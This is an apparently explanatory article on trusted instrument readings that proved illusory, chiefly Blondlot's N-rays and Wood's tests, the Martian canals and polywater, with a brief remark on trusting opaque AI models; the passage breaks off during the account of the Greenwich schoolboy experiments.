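# Trusted Instrument Readings That Proved Illusory, and What They Suggest About Trusting AI

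## What is an illusory instrument reading, and how can one be exposed?

An instrument reading is a report about the world that someone obtains through a device, such as the height of a mercury column or the line an astronomer draws while looking through a telescope. The definition includes the observer as well as the device, because the observer's eye or judgment helps produce the report. A reading is illusory if the thing it seems to reveal does not exist, or exists only in a quite different form. An artifact is a feature of a reading that comes from the instrument, the sample preparation or the observer rather than from the thing under study.

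Some illusory readings are famous because skilled scientists took them, published them and confirmed one another's results, even though the things they reported did not exist. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new radiation, which he called N-rays after Nancy, his city and university. From the late 1870s astronomers mapped a network of fine straight lines on Mars, known as the "canals". In the 1960s Soviet chemists described a dense and unusually stable form of water, later known as polywater, and laboratories in many countries then reported making it.

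### From the world to the written report

An instrument reading is the result of several steps. Some part of the world is in a certain state, a sample of it meets the device, the device changes, an observer notes the change, and someone writes down a claim about the world. An error can enter at any step, even with an instrument as simple as a thermometer. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) describes many of these possible errors in *Measurement of Temperature*, a chapter of its guide for weather services.

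An accurate instrument can still mislead if it measures the wrong thing, as when a thermometer on a roof measures air that doesn't represent the surrounding area. A weather station's temperature reading should represent the free air over as large an area as possible. Because air temperature can change steeply with height near the ground, WMO specifies measuring it between 1.25 and 2 metres above the ground and considers readings from the tops of buildings to be of doubtful use.

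The next possible source of error is the contact between the device and the sample, which here is the air touching the bulb. Rain on the bulb evaporates and cools it. Sunlight can cause a larger error because it warms the glass but barely warms the air. Under extremely unfavourable conditions, an ordinary station thermometer can differ from the air around it by 25 °C. The thermometer still works when this happens. It shows its own temperature, and the observer infers the air temperature by assuming the two are equal.

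The thermometer itself can also cause errors. Its glass bulb slowly contracts, which shifts the zero point by about 0.01 °C a year at first, even in the best glass. In an alcohol thermometer, some of the liquid clings to the tube wall when the temperature drops quickly, so the reading is too low.

The observer can also cause errors. If the observer's eye is above or below the top of the column, the column lines up with the wrong mark on the scale, an error known as parallax. The observer's presence disturbs the surroundings, so WMO wants the reading taken quickly. Scales seldom have divisions finer than a fifth of a degree, so the observer has to estimate the tenths. According to WMO, gross misreadings are usually off by 1, 5 or 10 degrees.

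The last link is the written claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains how specialists distinguish an instrument's indication from the measurement outcome. The indication is a state of the instrument, such as a thermometer's column standing at 21.3. The outcome is a claim about the object, with a unit and an estimate of uncertainty. To get from the indication to the outcome, someone must apply the corrections on the thermometer's calibration certificate and make assumptions about the surroundings, so two people can reach different outcomes from the same indication.

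These errors differ in how easily repetition uncovers them. A second look will usually catch a misreading of ten degrees, but it won't reveal that the sun is heating the thermometer. Ten careful observers could read a sunlit thermometer, agree to a tenth of a degree, and all be wrong by twenty degrees. This is a shared error, a mistake that several observers, techniques or models make because of a common cause. Agreement between readings is evidence only about the links they do not share.

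### Three kinds of failure

N-rays were a supposed form of radiation that did not exist. The evidence for them consisted of slight changes in the brightness of a weak spark or a phosphorescent mark, which experimenters judged by eye in a darkened room. The changes they reported came from errors in their own observation, not from any radiation. Even so, at least 30 supporting papers appeared in less than a year, as Hines recounts in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*.

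The canals of Mars were a misperception: astronomers saw straight lines where the planet had other markings. Evans and Maunder, in *Experiments as to the Actuality of the “Canals” observed on Mars* (1903), had schoolboys copy a drawing of the planet from their seats in a classroom. In one trial, the drawing contained no straight lines, but most of the boys drew canal-like lines anyway, especially those in the middle rows.

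The polywater readings were largely correct, but chemists attributed them to the wrong source. The liquid in their narrow tubes did behave unlike pure water, because it was contaminated. In 1969 the American spectroscopist Ellis Lippincott and his colleagues published a spectrum of the liquid that matched no known substance, which persuaded many doubters. They also found traces of silicon and sodium but judged the amounts too small to matter, according to the magazine Distillations. A better spectrometer would have given a sharper spectrum of the same contaminated sample.

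None of these cases involved deliberate deception, and fraud needs separate treatment because its remedies are different. Bauer (2002), in *‘Pathological Science’ is not Scientific Misconduct (nor is it pathological)*, argues that the researchers behind N-rays and polywater worked just as they had in research their colleagues admired. Blondlot had earlier won praise for judging the brightness of sparks by eye to show that X-rays travel at the speed of light.

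Famous cases can show how careful people go wrong, but not how often, because people choose the cases knowing how they ended. Irving Langmuir, the chemist who in 1953 named "pathological science" and listed its signs, took his examples from claims he already considered false. A false reading that nobody ever exposed cannot appear in such a collection, and one that a colleague caught before publication probably will not. Ideas that scientists wrongly ignored end up in a different collection. Bauer mentions Gregor Mendel's rules of heredity and Alfred Wegener's continental drift, each neglected for about four decades.

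### Theory, intervention and replication

A reading depends on two kinds of theory. A theory of the instrument explains how the device turns a state of the world into a reading. For a mercury thermometer, it includes the claims that mercury expands with heat much more than glass does and that the bulb settles at the temperature of its surroundings. A theory of the phenomenon describes what the reading is supposed to reveal. For the thermometer, this is the theory that temperature is the average energy of molecules in random motion. For N-rays, the theory of the instrument was that the rays brightened a phosphorescent mark, and the theory of the phenomenon was that metals and living bodies gave off the rays.

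An instrument can depend on the truth of the hypothesis it is used to test. Suppose someone uses a mercury thermometer in an experiment to find out whether objects expand when heated. The thermometer itself works because mercury expands when heated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this example from the philosopher Allan Franklin and his colleagues, who thought the circularity was harmless because the experimenter can first check the mercury thermometer against a gas thermometer that works on another principle.

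Scientists have three main ways of exposing an illusory reading, and one is to check it against theory. A reading is suspect if it contradicts something better established, or if the theory of the instrument implies that the device would have produced it whether or not it was true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) describes how the physicist Giacomo Morpurgo searched for free quarks, particles with a third or two thirds of the electron's charge. At first his apparatus gave charges of every size. Decades of experiments had shown that charge comes in fixed units, so the apparatus was probably at fault. When he moved two of its plates further apart, he found only whole units.

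An error can also go unnoticed because it agrees with theory. Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured the electron's gyromagnetic ratio, which relates its magnetism to its rotation, and stopped looking for mistakes once they got 1, the value their model of orbiting electrons predicted. Later experimenters repeated the measurement many times and settled on a value that disagreed with the model. Researchers tend to look hardest for faults in readings that surprise them, so an illusory reading that fits expectations may get little scrutiny.

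The second way to expose an illusory reading is intervention, in which the experimenter changes the supposed cause, the sample or the device and checks whether the reading changes as it should. A biologist who doubts that part of a cell is where the microscope shows it can inject fluid into that spot with a fine glass needle and watch what happens. Nobody could do this to Mars, but Evans and Maunder tested the observers by showing them something whose true appearance was known.

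In a null test, the experimenter runs the whole procedure knowing that the supposed cause is absent. If the reading appears anyway, something else is producing it. Robert W. Wood, an American physicist, ran a simple null test when he visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904. A steel file was supposed to give off N-rays, and his host said that he could see the hands of a dimly lit clock more clearly with the file near his eyes. Wood secretly replaced the file with a piece of wood of the same size and shape. In the letter to *Nature* that Hines reprints, he wrote that the wood worked just as well.

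Scientists sometimes run a null test by accident. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves because two detectors had registered pulses at the same moment. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relates, he also reported coincidences between two detectors when the data came from times four hours apart, which no passing wave could have caused. His critics, who saw no waves, had to show that their detectors could pick up a signal. They fed in pulses of known energy and recovered them. When they tried Weber's preferred method of analysis on such pulses, it failed to find them. A null test shows whether a procedure finds signals that are absent, while a known signal shows whether it can find ones that are present, so passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the other.

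Blinding means that the person who takes or judges a reading does not know what it is expected to be. Wood's trick with the file depended on this, since a man who knew he was looking past a piece of wood might well have seen no improvement. Photographic readings need blinding too. Blondlot's laboratory had photographs in which a spark looked brighter with N-rays than without, but the experimenter built up each image from five-second exposures and shifted the plate by hand. Wood suspected that the experimenter might unconsciously be exposing one image a fraction of a second longer each time. He proposed sealing wet paper inside one screen, which would block N-rays, and dry paper inside an identical one, which would let them through. One person would choose the screen and keep the record, while another, who did not know the choice, exposed a dozen or more plates.

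The remaining way to expose an illusory reading is independent replication, which means repeating the experiment in a way that does not share the original's possible sources of error. The number of repetitions matters less than where their errors could come from. Most of the laboratories that confirmed N-rays were French, and they relied on the same kind of judgment by eye, so each could repeat the original mistake.

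In his 1983 chapter *Microscopes*, the philosopher Ian Hacking describes a reading that proved real. An electron microscope shows small dark dots in blood platelets, and these might have been artifacts of the microscope. Researchers mounted slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid with lettered squares, to find the same spot again, and compared the electron images with images from a fluorescence microscope, which detects light that the stained specimen re-emits. The dots lay in the same places. Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, had expected to prove them artifacts but changed his mind within five minutes of seeing the pictures. The two processes have almost no physics in common, and Hacking thought it preposterous that they should produce the same false pattern by coincidence. The argument still needs a reason to believe that the techniques are unrelated, and that reason usually comes from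 theory. Partly because the ways of checking a reading depend on one another like this, philosophers disagree about which matters most.

### Relying on an instrument one does not understand

Behind the practical tests lies a philosophical question. May a person rely on an instrument without knowing how it works?

History offers a good deal of support for the idea that an instrument can be trustworthy before people correctly understand how it works. Galileo measured temperature in 1592 with air that contracted and drew water up a marked tube, and Fahrenheit made his mercury thermometer roughly a century later. Both came long before physicists established the conservation of energy, according to the encyclopedia article *Measurement and Measurement Theory*, although precise construction and calibration do draw on theories of heat. Microscopes are a stronger case because the accepted theory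 was wrong. Until Ernst Abbe explained in 1873 that the image depends on light the specimen diffracts, people assumed that a microscope worked by ordinary refraction. Hacking points out that they were still right to believe much of what they saw. In his view, people need theory to make a microscope but not to use one, and users learn to tell structure from artifact by cutting, staining and injecting specimens.

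The history of microscopy also contains failures. Xavier Bichat, often regarded as the founder of the study of tissues, banned microscopes from his laboratory in 1800, which Hacking considers sensible given the blurred images of the time. As late as the 1860s, microscopists were arguing over whether certain globules, which turned out to be artifacts, belonged to living matter.

A good record is therefore some reason to trust an instrument, but only for uses like those in which it earned the record. Blondlot's eye had been reliable in his work with X-rays. A thermometer may have passed a thousand checks indoors, but those checks don't show how sunshine will affect the bulb. Someone who knows that glass absorbs radiation can foresee the error, while anyone else has to test the thermometer outside to discover it. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, raise the same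 problem for AI models, whose workings are opaque and whose accuracy in training may not carry over to the settings where people use them.

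## What did Blondlot see, and what did Wood's tests show?

René Blondlot's work on X-rays led him to report N-rays. Wilhelm Röntgen had discovered X-rays at the end of 1895, and seven years later physicists still disagreed about what they were. Röntgen had suggested that they were waves that vibrate along the direction of travel, as sound does. Most physicists thought they were waves that vibrate across it, as light does, and a few thought they were fast neutral particles. In *Os “Raios N” de René Blondlot*, a history based on the original papers and letters, Martins traces Blondlot's attempt to settle the question.

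### From X-rays to a new ray

Blondlot's detector was a small electric spark. X-rays help a spark jump the gap between two pieces of metal, so a brighter spark suggests that X-rays are reaching it. In late 1902 he used this effect to compare the speed of X-rays with the speed of an electric pulse in a wire. He varied the length of the connecting wires and the distance from the gap to the X-ray tube, and watched how the spark changed. The two speeds seemed equal, which meant that X-rays travel at about the speed of light.

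That conclusion was correct, but the experiment may not have established it. Martins notes that the physicist Erich Marx later cast doubt on the measurements. Blondlot had also judged the spark by eye while looking for an answer that many physicists already expected. The apparent success still gave him confidence in the method.

Blondlot next looked for polarization. The vibrations of polarized light keep to one direction, which is possible only for a wave that vibrates across its path. He reasoned that polarized X-rays would strengthen a spark more at some angles of the gap than at others. He turned the gap and slid a lead plate in and out between it and the tube. The lead changed the spark when the gap was parallel to the electron stream inside the tube, but not when it was at right angles to the stream. On 7 January 1903 he wrote to the mathematician Henri Poincaré that he could not doubt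 the result.

Quartz and sugar rotate the polarization of light, and they seemed to do the same to these rays. This puzzled Blondlot, because substances that rotate polarized light also bend light, and nobody had managed to bend X-rays. He passed a thin beam from the tube through slits in two lead plates and put the spark gap to one side, out of the beam. When he placed a quartz prism in the beam, the spark grew brighter. To check whether the quartz was just scattering radiation in every direction, he turned the prism round and then replaced it with a flat slab of quartz. Neither change brightened the spark. A quartz lens seemed to focus the rays, and polished glass seemed to reflect them.

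X-rays did none of this, so on 23 March 1903 Blondlot told the Academy of Sciences in Paris that the tube was also giving off a new kind of ray. His reasoning was sound if the spark really changed. The conflict with earlier work on X-rays could equally have been evidence that the spark was an unreliable detector, but Blondlot trusted the spark. He tested alternative explanations only for what the rays might be doing, not for what the observer reported seeing.

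He soon reported other sources, including a gas lamp with a glowing mantle, hot silver and the Sun. The rays passed through aluminium, wood and black paper, but were stopped by lead or a single wet cigarette paper.

### Judging a faint light

Blondlot added two more detectors in May 1903, a small blue gas flame and a screen coated with calcium sulphide, which glows for a while after exposure to light. He reported that N-rays slightly brightened the flame, the spark and a screen that was already glowing, but could not make the screen glow on their own. An observer therefore had to judge whether a weak light had become slightly brighter, rather than whether a light was on or off.

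People are bad at judging changes in the brightness of a faint light, partly because of how the eye works. The Berlin physicist Otto Lummer pointed out in December 1903 that in the dark the retina's rods respond to weaker light than its cones do. A small eye movement can shift the image of a faint spot from an area with both rods and cones to an area with only rods, and the spot then looks brighter although it has not changed. Blondlot advised visitors to look towards the glowing object without fixing their attention on it, which probably made such shifts more likely. Poincaré saw nothing when he visited, and he blamed his inability to look in the way Blondlot advised.

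The lights also varied for ordinary reasons. Warmth makes a phosphorescent screen brighter. In England, S. G. Brown saw a screen brighten near the body and thought the body was emitting rays, until he traced the effect to heat. The spark varied even more, since it flickered all the time.

Blondlot also tried instruments that did not rely on judging brightness, and they detected nothing. In July 1903 he focused the rays on a red-hot platinum wire. The wire looked brighter, but its electrical resistance, which rises with temperature, stayed the same. A heat detector that responded to a candle 12 metres away did not respond to N-rays. Heinrich Rubens, a Berlin specialist in infrared radiation, wrote to him that an even more sensitive detector had not responded either. Blondlot concluded that the rays did not heat things. He could also have asked why the wire looked brighter if it was no hotter.

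By January 1904 Blondlot had sent the rays through an aluminium prism and located the bent beams by moving a thin phosphorescent line across them. He found eight beams and calculated a refractive index for each, a measure of how strongly aluminium bends it. An aluminium lens gave much the same values. One beam had an index of 1.48 with the prism and 1.50, 1.49 and 1.48 with the lens at three distances. He also measured wavelengths with three different gratings, and the results agreed fairly well. John Butler Burke, a physicist at Cambridge who had failed to see the rays himself, wrote that the wavelength measurements left him little doubt that the effect was objective.

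The Canadian physicist C. Schenck showed that Blondlot's apparatus could not have produced the refraction results. The rays passed through a slit 5 millimetres wide, 14 centimetres from the lamp, so each beam must have spread over about 2 degrees. By Blondlot's own figures, two neighbouring beams were only 1.5 degrees apart, so they would have overlapped and nobody could have distinguished them. Blondlot never replied. The wavelengths he now reported also conflicted with his earlier lens measurements, from which Georges Sagnac had calculated a wavelength of about 0.2 millimetres, more than ten thousand times longer. Consistent numbers are therefore weaker evidence than Burke supposed, because an observer who knows roughly where the next bright position should be may well find it there.

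### Why physicists believed him

An unknown ray was a plausible idea in 1903, because X-rays and radioactivity had both been discovered in the previous eight years and no theory had predicted either. Blondlot was 53 and had published dozens of papers. He had measured the speed of radio waves in air, which their discoverer Heinrich Hertz had not done, and his second value, 298,000 kilometres per second, was close to the speed of light, as theory required. The Academy had given him two prizes, and he was one of its correspondents. *The N-Ray Affair*, a 1980 article by the chemist Irving Klotz, mistakenly calls him a full member, an error Martins corrects.

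Other people said they saw the effects too. Early in 1904 the physicists Eleuthère Mascart, Louis Cailletet and Jean Becquerel travelled to Nancy. Mascart was an authority on optics and then president of the Academy, and Becquerel's father had discovered radioactivity. Blondlot wrote that the three repeated the experiments themselves and showed no doubt. Augustin Charpentier, of the Nancy medical faculty, reported that muscles and nerves gave off N-rays. In London the editor of *The Lancet* said he had confirmed this, and in Ireland F. Hackett repeated some of Blondlot's main experiments with apparent success.

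Published totals for N-ray papers differ because they include different things. The Academy's journal indexed 53 communications on N-rays in the first half of 1904, compared with 5 on radioactivity, and more than half of the 53 came from Nancy. The Spectator's *Science and Accuracy* (1907), reporting a study by the French psychologist Henri Piéron, gives 176 original papers between 1903 and 1906. MIT Libraries' *Year 44* gives nearly 300 articles by 1906, which probably includes reviews and commentary. Neither total separates support from criticism, but George Stradling did so in his 1907 survey of the affair, and the monthly figures Martins takes from him add up to 122 favourable and 49 unfavourable papers.

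The historian Mary Jo Nye, whose 1980 study Martins summarizes, attributes the enthusiasm mainly to social causes. She points to French pride, rivalry between Nancy and Paris, personal ambition, and some supporters' hope that the rays would provide evidence for spiritualism. Martins accepts most of this but objects that Pierre and Marie Curie faced much the same pressures, and their work on radioactivity was sound. Social pressure can explain why people wanted N-rays to exist, but it doesn't identify the fault in the experiments.

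The claims also became stranger and harder to refute. Blondlot announced a second type, N1 rays, which dimmed a screen instead of brightening it. He then reported that ordinary N-rays also dimmed a screen if the observer looked at it from the side. After that, a change in either direction could count as a detection. Jean Becquerel reported that chloroform, an anaesthetic, stopped sand and metals from giving off the rays.

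### Failures abroad

Physicists outside France had been failing to see the rays since 1903. That September, at a scientific discussion in Berlin, Rubens, Walter Kaufmann, Paul Drude and a Berlin colleague named Donath all said they had tried without success. They were cautious about their failures. Kaufmann blamed his own equipment, which did not run steadily enough, and Rubens said the experiments were very difficult.

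Blondlot attributed the failures to differences in people's eyes. He wrote that some people saw the changes at once, while others needed practice. Burke suggested that there might be a radiation to which some men were blind. The Spectator reports that some French defenders explained the failures by nationality, claiming that the Latin races had more sensitive brains, while fog had dulled the British and beer the Germans. Explanations like these protect a claim from every failed replication, because each failure can be blamed on the observer. Blondlot had also undercut his own explanation by writing in March 1904 that, out of a large number of people, he had met only three or four who could not see the effects.

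The most informative failure was that of Enrico Salvioni, professor of physics at Messina, because he began as a believer and for a time saw the rays. He moved a thin phosphorescent marker along the axis of a quartz lens and noted where it seemed to brighten, and at first the positions showed some regularity. When he moved the marker more carefully and measured in tenths of a millimetre, the number of bright positions grew to 50 or 60 in less than 20 centimetres. He still found bright and dark places when he switched off the lamp, removed the lens, or blocked the beam with lead. When he took precautions against suggestion, the changes became less distinct. Salvioni did not declare that N-rays were unreal, but he had run a null test on himself and published the result in July 1904, two months before Robert Wood went to Nancy.

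### Three hours in Nancy

Wood, an optics specialist from Johns Hopkins University, was in Europe for a scientific meeting at Cambridge, and Rubens urged him to visit Blondlot's laboratory in Nancy. He spent about three hours there in mid-September 1904. His letter to *Nature*, which Hines reprints, appeared on 29 September. It names neither Blondlot nor Nancy, but readers in the field knew whom he meant.

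Wood's hosts first showed him the spark through ground glass, with an aluminium lens concentrating the rays on the spark. A hand placed in the beam was supposed to dim the light. Wood saw no change, and they told him that his eyes were not sensitive enough. He then asked them to watch the glass and say when he put his hand in the beam. They were never right, and while he held his hand still in the beam, they reported that the glass was alternately bright and dark. The test was fair to Blondlot because it used the eyes that he considered sensitive.

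The next demonstration used the aluminium prism. Blondlot claimed that moving the phosphorescent line by less than a tenth of a millimetre changed its brightness, although the rays had come through a slit 2 or 3 millimetres wide. Wood was surprised that so wide a beam could contain such fine detail, and his hosts told him that this was one of the rays' astonishing properties. He then removed the prism in the dark room, which became the most famous part of the visit, though his letter gives it less than a sentence. The removal "did not seem to interfere in any way" with where the observers found the bright positions, which should have vanished because the prism was supposed to create them by bending the rays.

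Wood then asked the observers to tell from the screen whether he had placed the prism with its refracting edge to the left or to the right. Blondlot and his assistant failed in all three trials and blamed fatigue. Someone guessing would get all three wrong one time in eight, so the result is consistent with guessing. Three trials are too few to rule out a slight ability, but Blondlot claimed to see shifts of a tenth of a millimetre, and anyone who could do that should have found the task easy.

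The last tests used a large steel file, which was supposed to make spots of luminous paint look sharper when brought near them. Wood held the file behind his back and moved only his arm towards the spots, but his colleague described the same changes as before. A believer could have explained this away, because according to Charpentier a working arm also gave off N-rays. The clock test, in which Wood secretly replaced the file with a piece of wood, was harder to explain that way.

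### How much depends on Wood's word

Later accounts differ from Wood's letter. In his introduction to the letter, Hines dates the visit to 1903 and says *Nature* sent Wood to France, but the letter dates from September 1904 and presents the trip as Wood's own decision. MIT Libraries says Wood slipped the prism into his pocket. In Tes' *Historic Blunders*, a suspicious assistant notices Wood putting the prism back and thinks he is taking it out, and the N-rays then fail to appear although the apparatus is complete. If this happened, it was the best test of the day, because it would show that the reading followed the observer's belief in both directions. Wood's letter mentions neither the pocket nor the assistant's mistake.

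Even the letter is one man's testimony, and he arrived in doubt and made his substitutions in secret. The sociologist Malcolm Ashmore's 1993 article *The Theatre of the Blind* applies to Wood's story the suspicion that other writers apply only to Blondlot's. Martins asks whether any result could have changed Wood's mind, and whether Wood might have exaggerated or left out demonstrations that went well. Martins also calls the usual histories extremely credulous about the letter.

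This criticism of the letter is fair, and it is a good reason not to treat the missing prism as proof on its own. But it does little to support the case for N-rays, because other people had obtained similar results without Wood. Salvioni had seen bright positions with the lamp off. At a physiology congress in Belgium in early September, Piéron challenged Lambert, a Nancy physiologist, to look at a screen and say when someone brought a source of N-rays near it. Lambert declined, saying he was tired.

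Supporters had also begun publishing less before Wood's letter appeared. By Stradling's count, favourable papers fell from ten in July 1904 to one a month from August to October. Holidays explain only part of the drop, since the Academy's journal usually shrank by about 40 per cent in the summer. Martins attributes the rest to Salvioni's articles, studies of how the eye misjudges faint light, the incredible claims of Charpentier and Becquerel, and critical notes that Piéron had begun to publish in the *Revue Scientifique*, a widely read French weekly. In November, after Wood's letter, the count rose again to seven.

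### The photographs

Blondlot's best evidence was photographic. N-rays did not affect a plate directly, but if they brightened the spark, the brighter spark should leave a darker mark on the negative. He exposed one half of a plate to the spark with the rays blocked and the other half with the rays reaching the spark. He switched between the halves every five seconds until each had been exposed for 50 seconds. In 39 of 40 experiments, the image was stronger on the half exposed with N-rays. Poincaré, who had seen no effect himself, considered the photographs conclusive.

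Both images were on the same plate, so they shared an emulsion and went through the developer together. Later critics, MIT Libraries reports, blamed differences in emulsion, development and exposure time, but only the last fits this design. Exposure time was a real weakness, because the experimenter moved the plate by hand and knew which half was which. Wood also thought it odd that a plate should plainly show a change that the average eye could not see. Blondlot's answer, according to Scientific American's *Photographic Records of the Action of N-Rays* (1905), was to use a spark barely strong enough to mark the plate, so that a small change in its light made a large difference to the image. This meets Wood's objection, but the method would also magnify any small disturbance of the spark unrelated to N-rays.

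In November 1904 Blondlot addressed the timing by connecting the apparatus to a rotating drum that recorded every exposure. The totals for the two halves never differed by more than half a second in 50. He then gave the half without N-rays about a second more, and the N-ray half was still stronger in all 12 experiments. In 1905 he reported 35 more experiments, in which an assistant listened to the spark through a telephone receiver and they threw out any plate for which it had sounded irregular. All 35 showed the effect, 23 of them strikingly. Scientific American judged that the experiments "seem to be free from any objection".

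The improved procedure made blinding impossible, because the operator had to know which half was without N-rays in order to count an extra second for it. Burke had also suggested that the metal screen used to block the rays might be disturbing the spark electrically. Blondlot responded by earthing a metal shield around the spark and wetting the paper screen with salt water, which was supposed to let N-rays through. With salt water the two images came out equal. But salt water conducts electricity much better than pure water, so using it changed the screen's conductivity as well as its supposed transparency to N-rays.

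Nobody has shown exactly what produced the photographs. Robert Lagemann, who re-examined the affair in 1977, suspected Blondlot's laboratory assistant, Virtz, of supplying the results his employer wanted. Martins replies that Virtz could not have faked the final series, because a mechanical device recorded the timing. The strongest evidence against the photographs is that Burke, Rubens and Lummer could not reproduce them. Burke got equal images in Cambridge, and Rubens and Lummer got no effect in Germany. Jean Becquerel was said to have more than 100 successful plates, but he never published them. Piéron thought something real might be acting on the spark, but he denied that this would prove N-rays existed, because researchers had mostly described their properties from glowing screens. Martins rejects this argument because Blondlot had discovered the rays with a spark.

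### The tests that Blondlot did not take

Wood proposed an experiment with screens of wet and dry paper that would have settled the matter. The assistant would sometimes leave the same screen in place for two or three exposures in a row, so that the person working the plate could not predict which screen was there by assuming that they alternated. Wood also suggested that believers and doubters work together, as Victor Crémieu and Harold Pender had done the year before in a dispute over whether a moving electric charge produces magnetism.

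The *Revue Scientifique* proposed a simpler test that needed no photography. Someone would seal pieces of lead in some boxes and bars of tempered steel, a supposed source of N-rays, in other identical-looking boxes. Blondlot or his assistants would then say which boxes held the steel. Blondlot refused, saying the phenomena were "far too delicate for such a trial", and left everyone to form an opinion from their own experiments or from their confidence in other people's. His refusal is hard to reconcile with what he had written in November 1903, that a 200-watt lamp made the effects strong enough, he believed, for every eye to see at once.

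He did agree to a different test. Mascart, who had declined to give an opinion during the controversy, asked to see the prism experiment again, and the results appeared in January 1906. Four men, Blondlot, Mascart, Virtz and the Nancy physicist Camille Gutton, took turns moving a phosphorescent line past the prism and stopping where it brightened. Their positions agreed to within about two and a half millimetres. This agreement is not impressive, because the bright positions were only about 4 to 7 millimetres apart, and a man who stopped at random would usually have landed within 3 millimetres of one. Two of the men also missed a position that the others reported. Sceptics suggested that the observers had remembered the turns of the crank that moved the line, but Martins finds this implausible.

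Mascart's paper and one by Gutton on the same day were the last favourable reports the Academy received. A story that Blondlot went mad and killed himself still circulates, but The Skeptic's Dictionary points out that he had a Catholic burial with full rites, which the Church would probably have denied to a suicide. He died in 1930, aged 81, after years of further work on N-rays. He had deposited several sealed papers about the rays with the Academy, and Martins says nobody has ever studied those papers.

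## Why did careful astronomers draw canals on Mars?

Unlike N-rays, some of the markings astronomers reported on Mars are real. A good telescope shows dark patches, brighter ochre regions and white polar caps. In 1877 Giovanni Schiaparelli, director of the Brera Observatory in Milan, began to draw fine straight lines across the bright regions. Over the next thirty years other experienced observers drew the lines too, and some mapped more than a hundred.

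Schiaparelli called the lines *canali*, a word with several meanings in Italian. English writers translated it as "canals", which implies that somebody dug them. Schiaparelli took the dark areas of Mars for seas and the bright ones for land, and in 1893 he compared the lines to the English Channel and thought they had probably formed naturally. He also reported that a single line could later appear as two parallel ones, and almost all the lines on his 1888 map were double. *A complicated relationship* (Putnam and Sheehan, 2021) traces how these cautious reports became the basis for a theory of Martian engineers.

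### From lines to irrigation

The theory came from Percival Lowell, a wealthy Bostonian who had written books about Japan and Korea and had almost no experience of observing planets. At Christmas 1893 an aunt gave him a survey of everything astronomers had reported about Mars. By the following June he was observing from his own station at Flagstaff, Arizona. Just before leaving for Arizona, he had already told a Boston audience that the lines were probably the work of "some sort of intelligent beings".

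He was more hesitant in his observing notes. On 19 June 1894 he wrote, "With the best will in the world, I can certainly see no canals." In August he "only glimpsed" them, and in September he saw one canal as double but added that he did not believe it. By 8 November he could see a "spider's web" of lines around one dark spot "because I know it is there". He may have been learning to see faint detail or learning to see what he expected, and nobody can tell which from the notes.

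Lowell worked out his theory in July 1894, after one month of observing. He argued that Mars was an old planet with little water left outside its polar caps, and that its inhabitants had dug canals to irrigate it. He thought the canals were too narrow to see from Earth, but that the vegetation growing along them was visible as lines, and that the dark spots where the lines met were oases. *Mars As The Abode of Life*, his set of four magazine essays from 1895, discussed the planet's air and water before its canals and oases. By the time readers reached the lines, they had reasons to think that Mars could support life and that its inhabitants would need irrigation.

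Lowell's theory that the lines were irrigation canals made them easier to believe in, because engineers would have reason to build straight canals and crops would change colour with the seasons. He could also fit unrelated changes into the theory. In October 1894 a dust storm spread across the southern hemisphere of Mars and covered blue-green areas with an ochre haze. Lowell, who had been away from the telescope for about a month, did not recognise the storm and concluded that the vegetation had withered at the end of summer. In 1916 he wrote of his theory, "Not a single thing has been detected which it does not explain."

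The canals also looked more certain on paper than through the telescope. Lowell saw most of them in brief flashes, when the air steadied. In his notes he could write "glimpsed" or "suspected", but on a map he had to draw a line or leave it out. The map from his first season has 184 named canals. He was certainly diligent. According to the preface to his first book on Mars, dated November 1895, that season produced 917 drawings and sketches. Another observer, Leo Brenner, mapped 164 canals and said he had seen 34 of them with a telescope only 3 inches wide. The historian K. Maria Lane, whom Putnam and Sheehan quote, argues that astronomers gained prestige by adding features to the map, so a canal was nearly impossible to remove once a credible observer had put it there.

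Agreement between observers persuaded many people that the canals were real. A reviewer in the Edinburgh Review found it almost impossible to believe that Lowell's maps were wrong, partly because different people working independently from the drawings had produced substantially the same map. But the observers all knew Schiaparelli's maps. Lowell himself wrote in 1895 that it had once been the fashion not to see the canals, and that some observers were now producing "suspiciously accurate" copies of Schiaparelli's work.

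### Detail at the limit of vision

Even in perfect air, a telescope can show only so much detail. It spreads the light from each point on the planet into a small blur, so details that are too close together merge. The telescope's resolution is the smallest separation at which two details remain distinct. A wider lens makes the blur smaller and the resolution finer.

The Earth's air makes this worse. Light from Mars passes through moving pockets of warm and cool air, which bend it in slightly different directions, so the image shakes and smears. An observer may wait hours for a few steady seconds. A smaller aperture is less susceptible to this turbulence but has lower resolution, according to a Daily Maverick article on Lowell. For Mars, Lowell often covered part of his 24-inch telescope's lens, reducing the aperture to between 12 and 16 inches. This steadied the image but made fine details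 more likely to merge.

The eye has limits too, which Evans and Maunder measured with black dots and forked shapes on white paper. Most people missed a dot less than about 40 seconds of arc across, the size of a one-millimetre dot seen from five metres. To see that a fork had two prongs, they needed a gap of about 150 seconds, nearly four times as wide. Between those sizes, a person can tell that something is there but can't make out its shape, so a row of specks that size can look like a line.

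Even when the canals were in fashion, some observers did not see them. Edward Emerson Barnard, the most respected planetary observer of the time, had been willing to accept that the canals might be real, because Mars had been too low in the sky for him to see it well. In September 1894 he studied the planet with the 36-inch telescope at Lick Observatory in California, which was twice as wide as the one Lowell was then using. He saw a vast amount of detail but no straight, narrow lines. Near some of the supposed canals he found broad, diffuse, irregular streaks.

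### The boys at Greenwich

Maunder, an astronomer at Greenwich, had suggested in 1894 that the eye was combining details too small to see separately into canals. To test this, he and Evans used boys from the Royal Hospital School in Greenwich, mostly aged 12 to 14, because they knew nothing about the appearance of Mars or the dispute over its markings. The trials ran from July 1902 to May 1903.

About twenty boys at a time sat in rows in a glass-roofed room, facing a round picture 3 to 6 inches across. Across the trials, the seats ranged from 15 to 62 feet from the picture. Each boy had a sheet of paper with a circle on it and was told to draw everything he could see and be sure of, without looking at his neighbours' work. Nobody mentioned lines or dots. From these seats, the picture used in the main trials looked between one and a half and four times as wide as the full Moon, which is about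 the size Mars often looks in a telescope that magnifies 300 times.

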